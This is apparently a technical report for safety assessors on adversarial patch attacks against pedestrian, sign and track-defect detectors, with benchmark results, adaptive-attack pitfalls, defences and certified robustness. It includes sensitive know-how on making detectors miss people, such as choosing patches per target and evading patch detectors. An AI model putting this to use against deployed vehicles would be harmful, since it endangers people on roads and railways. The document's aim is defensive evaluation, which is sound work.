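Suppose a tester tries two patches on 200 people, all of whom the detector finds without an attack. Patch A hides 40 of them and patch B hides 50, and 15 people are in both groups. Recall is 80% under A and 75% under B. But an attacker who can choose the better patch for each person hides 40 + 50 − 15 = 75 people, and recall falls to 62.5%.

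The recall figure to report depends on the threat model. An attacker who prints a single pattern and uses it everywhere can reduce recall only to 75%. An attacker who targets a particular level crossing can film it, test both patterns on the footage using publicly available neural networks, and print the more effective one. The tester should report 62.5% for this attacker, even though the attacker may sometimes choose the wrong pattern. Such preparation is more plausible on a railway, where camera positions are fixed, than on a road.

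Averages over attacks hide much larger differences. Zheng and colleagues measured detectors' average precision for people. With a defence called Zmask, it averaged 56.7% over all attacks and detectors, but was only 6.4% for the worst combination of attack and detector. Two other defences, PAD and NAPGuard, were almost level on average, at 76.1% and 75.9%, but fell to 41.0% and 46.9% in the worst combination. Like the 75% in the example, each of these minimums is for a single attack, so an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image could do more damage.

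Each additional attack can only lower the combined recall, so the figure is hard to interpret without the number of attacks. Chance misses also lower it. If a random pattern makes the detector miss a person 2% of the time, and the tester tries ten such patterns with independent results, there is an 18% chance that the detector will miss the person at least once. The tester should therefore try as many random patterns as adversarial ones and combine their results by the same rule.

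### How the model and the patch change the result

*REAP* is large enough to show the effect of patch size. It contains 14,651 signs in real street photographs, and its software fits each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. The attackers have white-box access but make only one patch for each class of sign, using five example images. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or misclassified in the main version, which has 100 classes.

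| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The benchmark's best-known finding is that patch attacks fail on most signs, but this holds only for one patch, not for two large ones. The researchers consider the large patches less of a threat because people would notice them. But passers-by may take them for ordinary stickers and leave them in place, so this is weak reassurance for a driverless car.

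These results also include a real case in which ranking detectors by mAP gives the wrong order. With the two large patches, mAP was 18.2% for Faster R-CNN and 39.5% for DINO, although DINO missed more signs.

A less realistic simulation makes attacks look stronger. In the version with 11 classes, the smallest patch succeeded on 28% to 39% of signs, depending on the detector. When the researchers pasted a drawn sign with a patch into the photographs, as many earlier studies had done, the success rate rose to 57% to 89%. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. The difference varied too much between types of sign for a tester to correct the simpler simulation's results with a fixed factor.

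The choice of network affects measured robustness just as much, at least for sign classifiers. Many studies attack the same two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, named after datasets of American and German signs. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) compared these two and a third sign classifier, CNN-STN, with five general-purpose networks. On digital images, the sign classifiers were generally easier to fool than the general-purpose networks, two of which, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted the attacks. Much of the literature may therefore overstate how easily attackers can fool sign classifiers.

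The researchers also trained each of the three sign classifiers on both collections, printed altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them.

| Classifier | American signs, subtle change | American signs, visible change | German signs, subtle change | German signs, visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

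The same attack method succeeded in between 0% and 100% of trials, depending on the network, its training data and how visible the change was. No classifier mistook the unaltered stop sign for the attacker's target class. Pavlitska and colleagues counted only errors that produced this target, so the attack's success rate would be 0% even against a classifier that misread every altered sign as something else. They did not include the general-purpose networks in the tests with printouts.

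An applicant can't use an attack success rate from the literature as an estimate for its own detector, even if the published network has the same architecture.

### Weak attacks and adaptive attacks

High recall under attack can mean that the detector is robust or that the attack was poor. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers overestimated the robustness of 13 defences even after guidelines on testing had come out. Some errors were simple, such as running projected gradient descent for only 7 and 10 steps in two papers. At the time, the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks returned the last image of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

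A subtler error is to attack the detector as if it had no defence. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the detector. Values of 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and fails. The detector is still not safe, because raising 0.42 to 0.46 changes the rounded value to 0.5.

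If a defence blocks the gradient, the attacker can calculate one as if the defence left the values unchanged, then check whether the attack works with the real defence in place. If the defence changes the image at random, the attacker averages over many runs, as in expectation over transformation. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, can substantially bypass existing patch defences, so a test without one gives little evidence about the robustness of a defended detector.

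An assessor can recognise many faulty tests from their results alone. Pintor and colleagues developed most of the following signs for classifiers, but the reasoning also applies to detectors.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Success does not rise with the budget | A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does | More steps, another step size |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | Someone with the parameters can also use the black-box method | Another loss, a better gradient |
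| An attack with no limit fails | The attacker could replace the whole image | Another loss |
| The loss is still falling when the search ends | The attack stopped too early | More steps |
| The attack works on a copy without the defence but not on the full system | The attack ignores the defence | An adaptive attack |
| An image from the middle of the search works but the final one does not | The software discards its best result | Keep the best image |

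For the fourth sign, Pintor and colleagues consider the search unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss.

Two of these warning signs appear in *REAP*, in tests of detectors retrained on images with patches. A white-box attack on the retrained Faster R-CNN, using one patch per class, succeeded on 5.1% of road signs. A patch made for the retrained YOLOF succeeded on 7.0% when transferred to the same Faster R-CNN. Making a separate patch for each road sign raised the white-box success rate to 16.0%. *REAP* concludes that the gradient was sound, since this attack beat all the transferred ones. But an applicant who had stopped at 5.1% would have reported less than a third of the success rate a more determined attacker could achieve.

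The retrained DINO detector's results are harder to explain. It missed 9.4% of signs without a patch, but only 1.8% with the smallest patch and 1.2% with the next larger one, so the patches seemed to help it. The researchers suspect that it had overfitted to the patches it saw in training, and they call for more research before anyone relies on the result.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a detector is robust. As Pintor and colleagues point out, software tests can't prove that a program has no bugs either.

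### What a test report should contain

Reports also need to include attacks that failed. Bagley and colleagues tried their patches on unfamiliar detectors in physical tests, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Those results would have been among the most useful in the paper for an approval authority, because a real attacker will often lack access to the detector. A manufacturer, by contrast, has an incentive to leave out the attacks that worked, so an assessor should ask for a list of every run.

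Confidence intervals have to reflect the number of independent trials. If the detector misses a dummy in 7 of 10 approaches, a 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Suppose each approach has 200 frames and the detector misses the dummy in every frame of those seven. Treating the 2,000 frames as independent would give an interval of 68% to 72%, which is far too narrow.

The following template uses the earlier example of patches A and B, with two weaker patches added. All entries are illustrative.

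| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Detector 4.2 with a checksum of its parameters; input of 1,280 × 720 pixels; confidence threshold 0.50; no tracking |
| Objects | 200 people within 2 m of the rails, each in a different scene, 34 to 60 m away |
| Attacker's access | White-box, including any defence |
| Budget | One digital patch, 0.6 × 0.6 m at the person's distance, any colours; 1,000 steps |
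| Number of tries | Four patches, A to D, each tested on all 200 people |
| Counting rule | A person is missed if no "person" box above the threshold has an IoU of at least 0.5 with her; partial boxes listed separately |
| Controls | No patch: 200 people found; four random patches of the same size: 188 people found under all four |
| Recall under attack | 80% for A, 75% for B, 62.5% for the best choice per person; results by distance attached |
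| Interval | 56% to 69% for the combined recall, at 95% confidence |
| Failed attacks | C hid 3 people, all of whom A also hid; D hid nobody |
| Checks on the attack | Success rose with patch size; a patch covering the whole image hid everyone; patches from two other networks did worse than A and B |

When the manufacturer retrains the detector, the tester has to make new patches. Reusing the old ones would only test whether they transfer to the new version, which could pass simply because its parameters have changed.

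## Choosing defences and proving what they do

If attacks make a detector miss too many people, the manufacturer can retrain the network, filter its input, look for patches, check its output against rules or add another sensor. For most of these defences, the only evidence is that the attacks someone tried on them failed. A few come with a proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed, but so far these proofs cover only a minority of objects when the patch is on the object itself.

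### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network while training it and teaches it the correct output for the altered images. Yan and Yin express this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training image, y for its true labels and J for the training error. The inner maximum is an attack, usually projected gradient descent, that searches for the most harmful change δ within the limit ε. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. With ten attack steps, each image needs about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, but the finished network runs as fast as one trained without attacks.

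Adversarial training gives no worst-case guarantee, because projected gradient descent may miss the most harmful change (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*). In the REAP benchmark, for example, a retrained Faster R-CNN failed about three times as often once each sign had its own patch.

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at its normal task. Lechner and colleagues tested this on a small robot that follows a person. One network switched the robot on and off in response to gestures seen by a camera, and another steered it using lidar. Normally trained networks controlled the robot best, although adversarial patterns could make it crash. Networks trained to be provably immune to such patterns performed significantly worse in real use, and the strictness of the robustness requirement had the largest effect on performance.

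The result concerns a small robot, so it doesn't predict how much recall a pedestrian detector would lose. A developer who claims adversarial training as a defence should report recall on clean images before and after the training, broken down by distance, because an average can hide a loss on distant people, who appear small in the image.

### Filtering and distillation

An input filter is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the detector. A wavelet filter splits the image into coarse brightness and fine differences, then weakens the differences. In the simplest version, two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.40 and 0.44 become an average of 0.42 and a difference of 0.02 on either side. Dropping the difference sets both pixels to 0.42.

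If an attacker raises one of the pixels by 0.02 and lowers the other by 0.02, the filter removes the attack. If the attacker raises both by 0.02, the average rises to 0.44 and the attack passes through. An attacker who knows about the filter will therefore choose coarser changes. The filter also erases fine detail from clean images, so it can erase most of a person five pixels tall or a thin crack in a rail.

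Distillation trains a network to reproduce another network's outputs as well as the correct labels. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Rail Detection*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried distillation and the wavelet filter on a model that detects track defects. They combined the filter with adversarial training and introduced attacked images gradually during distillation.

| Reported improvement | Filter with adversarial training | Distillation |
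|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.1% | 13.0% |
| Recall | not stated | 13.5% |
| mAP at an IoU of 0.50 | 62.8% | 20.0% |
| mAP averaged over IoU 0.50 to 0.95 | not stated | 28.0% |

The filter and adversarial training worked better together than either did alone. But the abstract gives only the improvements, not the starting values or whether the gains are relative. If an attack had cut recall to 0.40, a relative gain of 13.5% would raise it to 0.45, and a gain of 13.5 percentage points would raise it to 0.54. Either way, the network would still miss about half of the defects.

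The abstract mentions neither an adaptive attack nor any loss of accuracy on clean images. Until someone shows that the defences work against an attacker who knows about them, an assessor should give them no credit as security measures. They may still help against accidental noise. Zheng and colleagues add that denoising works less well against patches, because nothing limits how strongly a patch may change its pixels.

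### Finding the patch

Other defences search the image for something that looks like a patch. One of these, *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025), examines the output of the detector's first layer, which maps how strongly the network responds to each part of the image. A patch tends to cause a dense cluster of strong responses.

Earlier methods marked every response above a fixed threshold as suspicious, so an attacker could design a patch that stays just below it. SpaNN uses 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the strongest response in the image. At each one, it keeps the responses above the threshold, groups neighbouring ones into clusters and records four numbers:

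- how many responses remain;
- how many clusters they form;
- the average distance between points in a cluster;
- how much that distance varies between clusters.

A small neural network then uses the resulting 80 numbers to compute a score for whether the image contains a patch.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN with a YOLOv2 detector, mostly on a patch they hadn't used in training. They used either one copy covering 20% of the detected object's box or two copies covering 10% each. The table shows the share of images each method correctly classified as clean or attacked, where guessing would score about 50%. It includes only attacks that fooled the detector.

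| Images | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, one patch | 90% | 88% | 69% | 67% | 66% |
| People, two patches | 95% | 93% | 62% | 60% | 70% |
| Everyday objects, one patch | 86% | 80% | 65% | 58% | 57% |
| Everyday objects, two patches | 91% | 84% | 62% | 53% | 65% |

SpaNN also recognised most patches that failed to fool the detector, which could warn an operator that someone is trying out attacks. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of patches. Using 10 thresholds instead of 20 gave nearly the same accuracy in less time.

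The researchers describe the false alarm rate as very low, but even one false alarm in 1,000 frames would mean one every 40 seconds in a vehicle that processes 25 frames per second. KTH's railway research group partly funded the work, but none of the test images came from a railway.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, which minimised

(1 − γ) · L + γ · S,

where L is the loss for hiding people, S is SpaNN's score and γ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. They trained five patches for each of seven values of γ. Patches that evaded SpaNN lost their effect on the detector even faster, so the researchers consider SpaNN robust.

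This evidence is weaker than it looks. A tiny change to a patch usually leaves the clusters unchanged, so S gives the attacker no useful gradient unless the attack replaces thresholding and clustering with a smooth approximation. Without one, raising γ mainly makes the attack optimise less strongly for hiding people, which produces a weaker patch that is harder to notice. That would also explain why the same patches evaded Themis and Jedi, although the attack didn't target those defences. An assessor should ask how the attack computed its gradient.

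SpaNN only raises an alarm, so the developer has to decide what the vehicle does next. One option is to cover the patch in the image. Bunzel and Gelbing (2025) found in *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion* that covering a located patch neutralises it. Filling the area with generated content takes more computation and often led to new false detections. If the train stops instead, an attacker can cause delays with any pattern that sets off the alarm.

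A defence can locate patches accurately and still protect people poorly. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet, which looks for regions unlike those in normal images, gave the best protection. Average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with NutNet, falling to 55.8% in NutNet's worst combination of attack and detector. Another defence, PAD, came close on average but took about 30 seconds per image. In the physical tests, defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of straight in front of the patch, with average precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The camera on an approaching train is within this range when the person wearing the patch faces the train.

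### Checking detections against rules

A developer can also check each detection with simple software that contains no neural network. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, did this for three German shunting signals that all use two parallel half-discs. The signal means stop (Sh0) when the half-discs are horizontal, and permits movement when they are at 45° or 90° (Sh1 or Wn7).

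The detector, a YOLOv8 network, passes the image, the box and the class to a checker. The checker traces the outlines inside the box and looks for two that don't overlap, have areas and angles within 20% of each other, and lie within 18° of the expected direction. If it finds no such pair, it rejects the detection. The researchers call the data passed to the checker a certificate, so "certified control" does not mean certified robustness or approval by an authority.

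They tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images, made by pasting altered pictures of signals into views from trains. The checker reduced false detections across the three networks from 14,086 to 5. Recall fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, for example from 0.52 to 0.47 for the largest network. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds.

Roßbach and Leuschel didn't test any attacks. Their rules should stop an appearing attack whose pattern looks nothing like a signal to a person, but not a hiding attack, because a checker that only rejects detections can't find a signal the network has missed. An attacker could also target the checker itself, using a mark that breaks up the outline of a stop signal to make it reject a correct detection.

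Simulations from the same project show how much such rejections matter. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) combined the checker with a "safety shield", which has the signals' locations and stops the train if the detector finds no signal where there should be one. They simulated each combination 500 times.

| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation |
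|---|---|
| Safety shield only | 82.8% |
| Shield and checker, with stop signals exempt from checking | 80.4% |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% |

The checker made the train less safe. In some runs, the detector correctly read a signal as permitting movement, and the signal then changed to stop. The checker rejected the new detection, the shield no longer applied, and the train passed the stop signal. With neither protection, every run was safe, but only because the train stopped almost at once for a stop signal that wasn't there.

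Obstacles are harder to check this way, because no short list of rules describes the outline of a person, and a second kind of sensor can help more. Roßbach and Leuschel mention a proposed railway system that relies on its sensors failing independently. Attackers have built objects that fool camera and lidar together, so an applicant has to show by testing that the second sensor's miss rate stays the same when the pattern is present.

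### How masking leads to a proof

Certified defences come with a proof about all attacks in a stated set, not just those someone has tried. The main one for object detectors is *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), which protects an ordinary detector against a single patch without knowing the patch's size, shape or position.

ObjectSeeker first draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. This gives 120 masked images in addition to the original. Unless the patch is very large, it lies entirely on one side of some of the lines. When that side is blacked out, the masked image contains none of the patch, so the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in it.

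The same person may now have dozens of boxes. ObjectSeeker deletes a box detected in a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap strongly and replaces each group with one box that encloses it.

An attacker might try to abuse this step by planting a box in the original image that causes the software to delete a good one. But the planted box must cover more than 60% of the good box, so if the good box fits the person closely, the planted one covers part of her too. The guaranteed share of the person that some box will cover is

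(0.6 · A − B) / P,

where A is the area of the good box, B is the part of it outside the person's true box, and P is the area of the true box.

Suppose a person's true box has 10,000 pixels and a patch covers her legs. With the lower part of the image masked, the detector draws a box of 5,000 pixels around her upper body, 500 of which lie outside the true box. The guaranteed share is (3,000 − 500) / 10,000, or 25%. If 3,500 pixels lay outside, the result would be negative and there would be no guarantee.

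To certify an object, the tester repeats this calculation for every position the patch could take. If, for every position, at least one patch-free view gives a good enough box, the proof holds whatever colours the patch has, even if the attacker knows the network and the defence completely. Certified recall is the share of objects in the test set that pass.

### What the certified figures cover

Xiang and colleagues report the following results for one square patch that covers 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs. The underlying detectors, YOLOR and Swin, are set to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO when there is no attack.

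| Detector and images | Average precision without and with the defence | Certified recall, patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3%, 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9%, 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3%, 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6%, 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

"Far away" means the gap between patch and object is more than 10% of the image's height and width. Any patch that overlaps the object's box counts as being on the object, including a pattern on a wall directly behind a person.

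With YOLOR on VOC, the proof covers 18 of every 100 objects when the patch is on the object. The detector finds another 62 without an attack, but nobody knows how many of them an attacker could hide. For the certified 18, the proof guarantees that the detector outputs a box of the correct class that overlaps the object at least slightly, so a box around a person's shoe would count as detecting the person. Requiring the box to cover more of the object considerably lowers certified recall when the patch is on the object.

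The guarantee doesn't cover appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker may make them easier, because a false box in any of the 120 masked images can end up in the output.

The certification also covers only one patch. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 images and certified 5.1% of objects with patches on them. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so this figure is an estimate rather than a proof.

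Stating patch size as a share of the image doesn't work well for railways. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 1% is a square of 144 by 144 pixels. With the camera assumed earlier, a person 34 m away is about 59 pixels wide and 197 tall, so this square would cover her full width and most of her height, and no detector could find her reliably. A patch 0.6 m wide covers only 70 by 70 pixels at that distance, or 0.24% of the image. The applicant should therefore certify against patches of a stated size in metres.

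Masking also leaves less of a distant person visible. In an image 1,080 pixels high, 30 horizontal lines are about 35 pixels apart, so a mask may have to extend up to 35 pixels beyond the edge of the patch. If a 0.6 m patch covers the middle of the person at 34 m, at least 28 pixels of her remain visible above or below it. At 88 m, where a train travelling at 40 km/h has to start braking, she is 77 pixels tall, and in the worst case only about 4 pixels remain visible. More lines would help, but each one adds two runs of the detector.

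The defence needs 121 runs per image. Xiang and colleagues made it 6.6 times as fast by using eight graphics processors, and with other improvements they cut the delay to 40 milliseconds on VOC, fast enough for 25 frames per second. They also suggest applying it to only some of the frames, but then the guarantee covers only those frames.

### Newer certified methods

As of October 2026, ObjectSeeker still seems to be the best certified defence for object detectors. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues included only one other, ObjectSeeker's predecessor DetectorGuard. Combined with YOLOR, DetectorGuard certified 12.0% of VOC objects and 3.0% of COCO objects with a patch on them. More recent research has concentrated on classifiers.

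*PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies precision and recall for networks that list the objects in a picture without locating them. For a train, this could prove that the network reports a person in view, but not that it can tell whether the person is on the track or the platform. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certifies that a defence either classifies a patched image correctly or raises an alarm. It reports a success rate above 80% against actual patch attacks for every dataset and patch size tested, and the test data included traffic signs. A car that locates a sign with a detector and then reads it with a classifier could use such a method for the reading, but the proof wouldn't help if the detector missed the sign.

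*MRCert* (2026) addresses a limitation of most certificates. To certify an object with ObjectSeeker, the tester needs its true box and an image without a patch. A vehicle in service has neither, so it can't determine whether the person ahead is among the 18%. *MRCert* is meant to certify predictions on images that may already contain a patch, but again only for classifiers.

### Smoothing and formal verification

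Randomised smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an image, protects against small changes spread over the whole image but gives little protection against patches. In the earlier example, the guarantee covered changes up to a length of 0.58. A patch of 70 by 70 pixels has 14,700 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a length of √14,700 × 0.5, or about 61. Covering that change at the same class probabilities would require noise about 100 times stronger, which would hide the image completely.

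Voting is also harder with detectors, because each noisy copy can produce a different number of boxes in slightly different places. The developer first has to decide which boxes belong together. The process is also slow. If one run takes 2 milliseconds, 1,000 noisy copies take 2 seconds, during which a train at 40 km/h covers 22 m.

Formal verification calculates limits on what the network can output. One method, interval bound propagation, replaces each colour value x with the range from x − ε to x + ε and calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible confidence for a person stays above the threshold, no change within ε can hide that person from the detector.

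The calculated ranges are often much too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third computes their difference. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two values as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. In a large detector, the calculated minimum confidence can fall to zero even if no real attack works, and then the calculation proves nothing. Gruteser and colleagues note that verification methods in general are hard to scale to large networks. Verification is more realistic for a small component, such as a classifier that reads a cropped image of a signal.

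### From pixels to a railway line

ObjectSeeker's proof applies to pixels in a recorded image. In one respect, it is stronger than a street or railway needs, because it holds whatever colours the attacker gives the pixels in the patch. It therefore also covers any change that printing, weather or the camera could make to the pattern, as long as nothing outside the patch changes.

On a real railway line, the image outside the patch also changes. A bright poster can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the rest of the picture. A projector or laser scatters light beyond its target, and image compression blurs the edges of the patch into its surroundings. Certifying against a slightly larger patch covers the blurred edges, but not a change in exposure or an attacker who puts up a second poster.

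Each certificate also covers only one object in one image. A certified recall of 60% on test images from a railway line is therefore, like any other recall figure, only a statistical estimate of the share of people on that line who would be protected, and it depends on the images representing the people and conditions the train will meet.

| Defence | Assumption | Measured gain | Known failure | What an assessor may credit |
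|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Real attacks resemble those used in training | A retrained sign detector failed on 5.1% or 16.0% of signs, depending on the attack | Stronger or different attacks; worse normal performance | Recall under new attacks on the final network |
| Filtering | The attack consists of fine detail | Track defects: mAP up 62.8%, together with adversarial training | Coarser changes; loss of small objects | Nothing against attackers without an adaptive test |
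| Distillation | Real attacks resemble those used in training | Track defects: recall up 13.5% | No adaptive attack reported | Nothing against attackers without an adaptive test |
| Patch detection | Patches leave recognisable traces | SpaNN: 86% to 95% of images classified correctly | False alarms; patches designed to evade it | Recall of the whole system under an adaptive attack, with the false alarm rate |
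| Rule checks | Simple rules describe the object | False signals cut from 14,086 to 5 | Missed signals; rejected stop signals | Fewer false detections of the classes checked |
| Second sensor | The attack affects only one sensor | Depends on the fusion rule | Objects built to fool both | Measured miss rate with the pattern present |
| Masking (ObjectSeeker) | One patch; no change outside it | Certified recall of 12% to 23% with the patch on the object | Several patches, small objects, appearing attacks | Certified recall on images from the route, for a stated patch size |
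| Randomised smoothing | Small total change to the image | Proof for classifiers within a small radius | Patches | Protection against slight tampering with image data |
| Formal verification | Small change to each colour value | Proofs for small networks | Large networks | A proof for a small component, within its stated limits |

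## What adversarial results can count for as safety evidence

An attack test can be well designed and honestly reported but still prove little about safety. Some researchers treat attacks as a security matter that distorts a safety case, while others see them as signs of weaknesses that ordinary conditions can also trigger. A more cautious view is that attacks help find faults but can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The strictest view is that only a mathematical guarantee counts as safety evidence. Which view is right depends on the claim the result is meant to support.

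### Security problem or safety evidence

Yan and Yin count adversarial examples among the security risks of software-controlled machines, although they also devote a section to how attacks relate to the safety of the intended functionality. ISO 21448, the standard for that kind of safety, excludes cyber threats, so if attacks are a security risk, their results belong in the cybersecurity team's evidence and not the safety team's. Otte and colleagues' view that a system will rarely encounter malicious inputs also supports leaving attack results out of the safety evidence.

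Attack results can also lead developers to make a detector less safe. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, complained that researchers sometimes wrote "robustness" when they meant only robustness to attacks. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a detector and raises its recall under a patch from 40% to 70%, while recall without a patch falls from 99% to 97%. The new version looks much more robust, but it misses three times as many people when nobody wears a patch. If a share q of the people the vehicle meets wear the patch, the old version misses 0.01(1 − q) + 0.6q of them all and the new one misses 0.03(1 − q) + 0.3q. The new version misses fewer people overall only if q is above 6.25%, or one person in 16.

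The example doesn't justify leaving attacks out of the safety case, though. Surveys have also questioned whether attacks are much of a security matter. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) treats attacks on stop signs as a robustness problem rather than a security one, because an attacker could more easily cover or remove the sign. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found few situations where a lack of robustness had strong security consequences. It also found that papers use the same measure of robustness whether they claim to study safety or security, so knowing which one a study claims to address doesn't help an assessor interpret its figures.

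Engineers at the car supplier Bosch have made the most detailed argument for treating attacks as safety evidence. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, use the chain of causes from ISO 21448. A condition in the scene triggers a weakness in the network, the network gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In their example, the trigger is an adversarial patch, the network misses a stop sign, and the car doesn't stop.

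They call the weakness brittleness. A brittle network's output changes greatly when the image changes but the meaning of the scene does not. Light, weather and sensor noise can cause this, as can an attack. Brittleness also appears in ordinary video, when a detector finds an object in one frame and loses it in the next although almost nothing has moved. In an earlier Bosch paper, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues took a special interest in patches because an attacker can change the surroundings instead of hacking into each vehicle.

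The Bosch engineers apply ISO 21448's concepts to deliberate attacks, which the standard excludes. A safety team can still take responsibility for the detector's weakness and leave the attacker to the security team.

But these failures may have different causes, even though they are all called "brittleness". A detector may miss a person in fog because little contrast is left, and miss the same person behind a patch because the patch produces strong responses elsewhere in the network. Abrecht and colleagues themselves warn that very different triggers can lead to the same wrong output and need different remedies. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an applicant can learn anything about detection in fog from an attack result.

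### Whether robustness to attacks predicts robustness to weather

The experimental results conflict, and most of them concern classifiers. Laugros and colleagues trained networks to recognise five kinds of animal and divided each network's accuracy on disturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones. Under one common kind of random noise, this ratio was 0.81 for a normally trained network and 0.99 for a network trained with a different kind of noise. Training with one kind of blur likewise protected against other kinds. Beyond noise and blur, they found no such overlap between the ordinary disturbances on their list. They also concluded that robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary disturbances are independent. They call this a proof, but it rests on experiments with a few networks and a small set of classes.

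*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. It compared 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Designs that did better under attack also tended to do better under the strongest versions of 15 simulated disturbances, except for changes in contrast.

Such a correlation may only mean that some networks are better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) show how this can mislead in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. If network A falls from 80% accuracy on standard images to 75% on new ones, and network B falls from 90% to 76%, B is still more accurate on the new images but has lost far more accuracy. They therefore predicted each network's accuracy on new images from its accuracy on standard ones, and credited it only with accuracy above that prediction.

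With this correction, robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, was at best a weak guide to robustness on unaltered photographs from new sources. The comparison covered 204 networks and 213 test conditions. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped with several kinds of natural change, and it didn't always work.

Adversarially trained networks were steadier from one video frame to the next, but less accurate overall. On two sets of video clips, the researchers took each network's worst result among neighbouring frames. By this measure, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points more accurate than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Their accuracy was still 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of the same type of network without such training. Steadiness helps tracking software, but it hardly makes up for missing more people.

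Whether adversarial training helps or harms may depend on what the network learns to rely on. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a simple classifier with two features. One always matches the correct answer, and the other usually does in the training data but not everywhere. For a railway, the reliable feature might be the shape of a human body, and the unreliable one an orange jacket that nearly everyone on the track wears in the training images.

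If orange is easier to recognise than the shape, training on attacked images can make the classifier rely on orange even more, and it will then miss more children in grey coats. If the shape is easier to recognise, the same training can reduce the reliance on orange. When the training data were only moderately one-sided, training on attacks that limit the change to each value reduced reliance on the misleading feature in a wide range of cases. The analysis uses only artificial data, so a manufacturer can't use it to determine which case applies to a real detector. Still, it gives a reason to check recall separately for people without warning jackets after any adversarial training.

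The best evidence on detectors concerns simulated weather, not attacks. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) found that detectors that handled simulated disturbances better also handled real rain, snow and fog better. This supports using simulated rain to test how a detector will perform in real rain.

None of these studies compared a detector's recall under a patch with its recall in bad weather or on worn signs. A manufacturer could do so by taking ten or so development versions of its detector with similar recall on ordinary images, measuring each version's recall under a patch and in recorded rain, and checking whether the two rankings agree. Without such a comparison, an attack result can suggest where to look for weather problems, but an assessor shouldn't accept it in place of a weather test.

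### One successful attack and many failed ones

The claim "No patch up to 0.6 m wide hides a person from this detector" covers every possible patch, so one patch that works refutes it. The tester only has to show that the patch was within the stated size and that the detector finds the same person without it. The claim "Recall under these patches is at least 95%" allows for some misses, so to refute it the tester needs enough misses to show that the true recall is below 95%.

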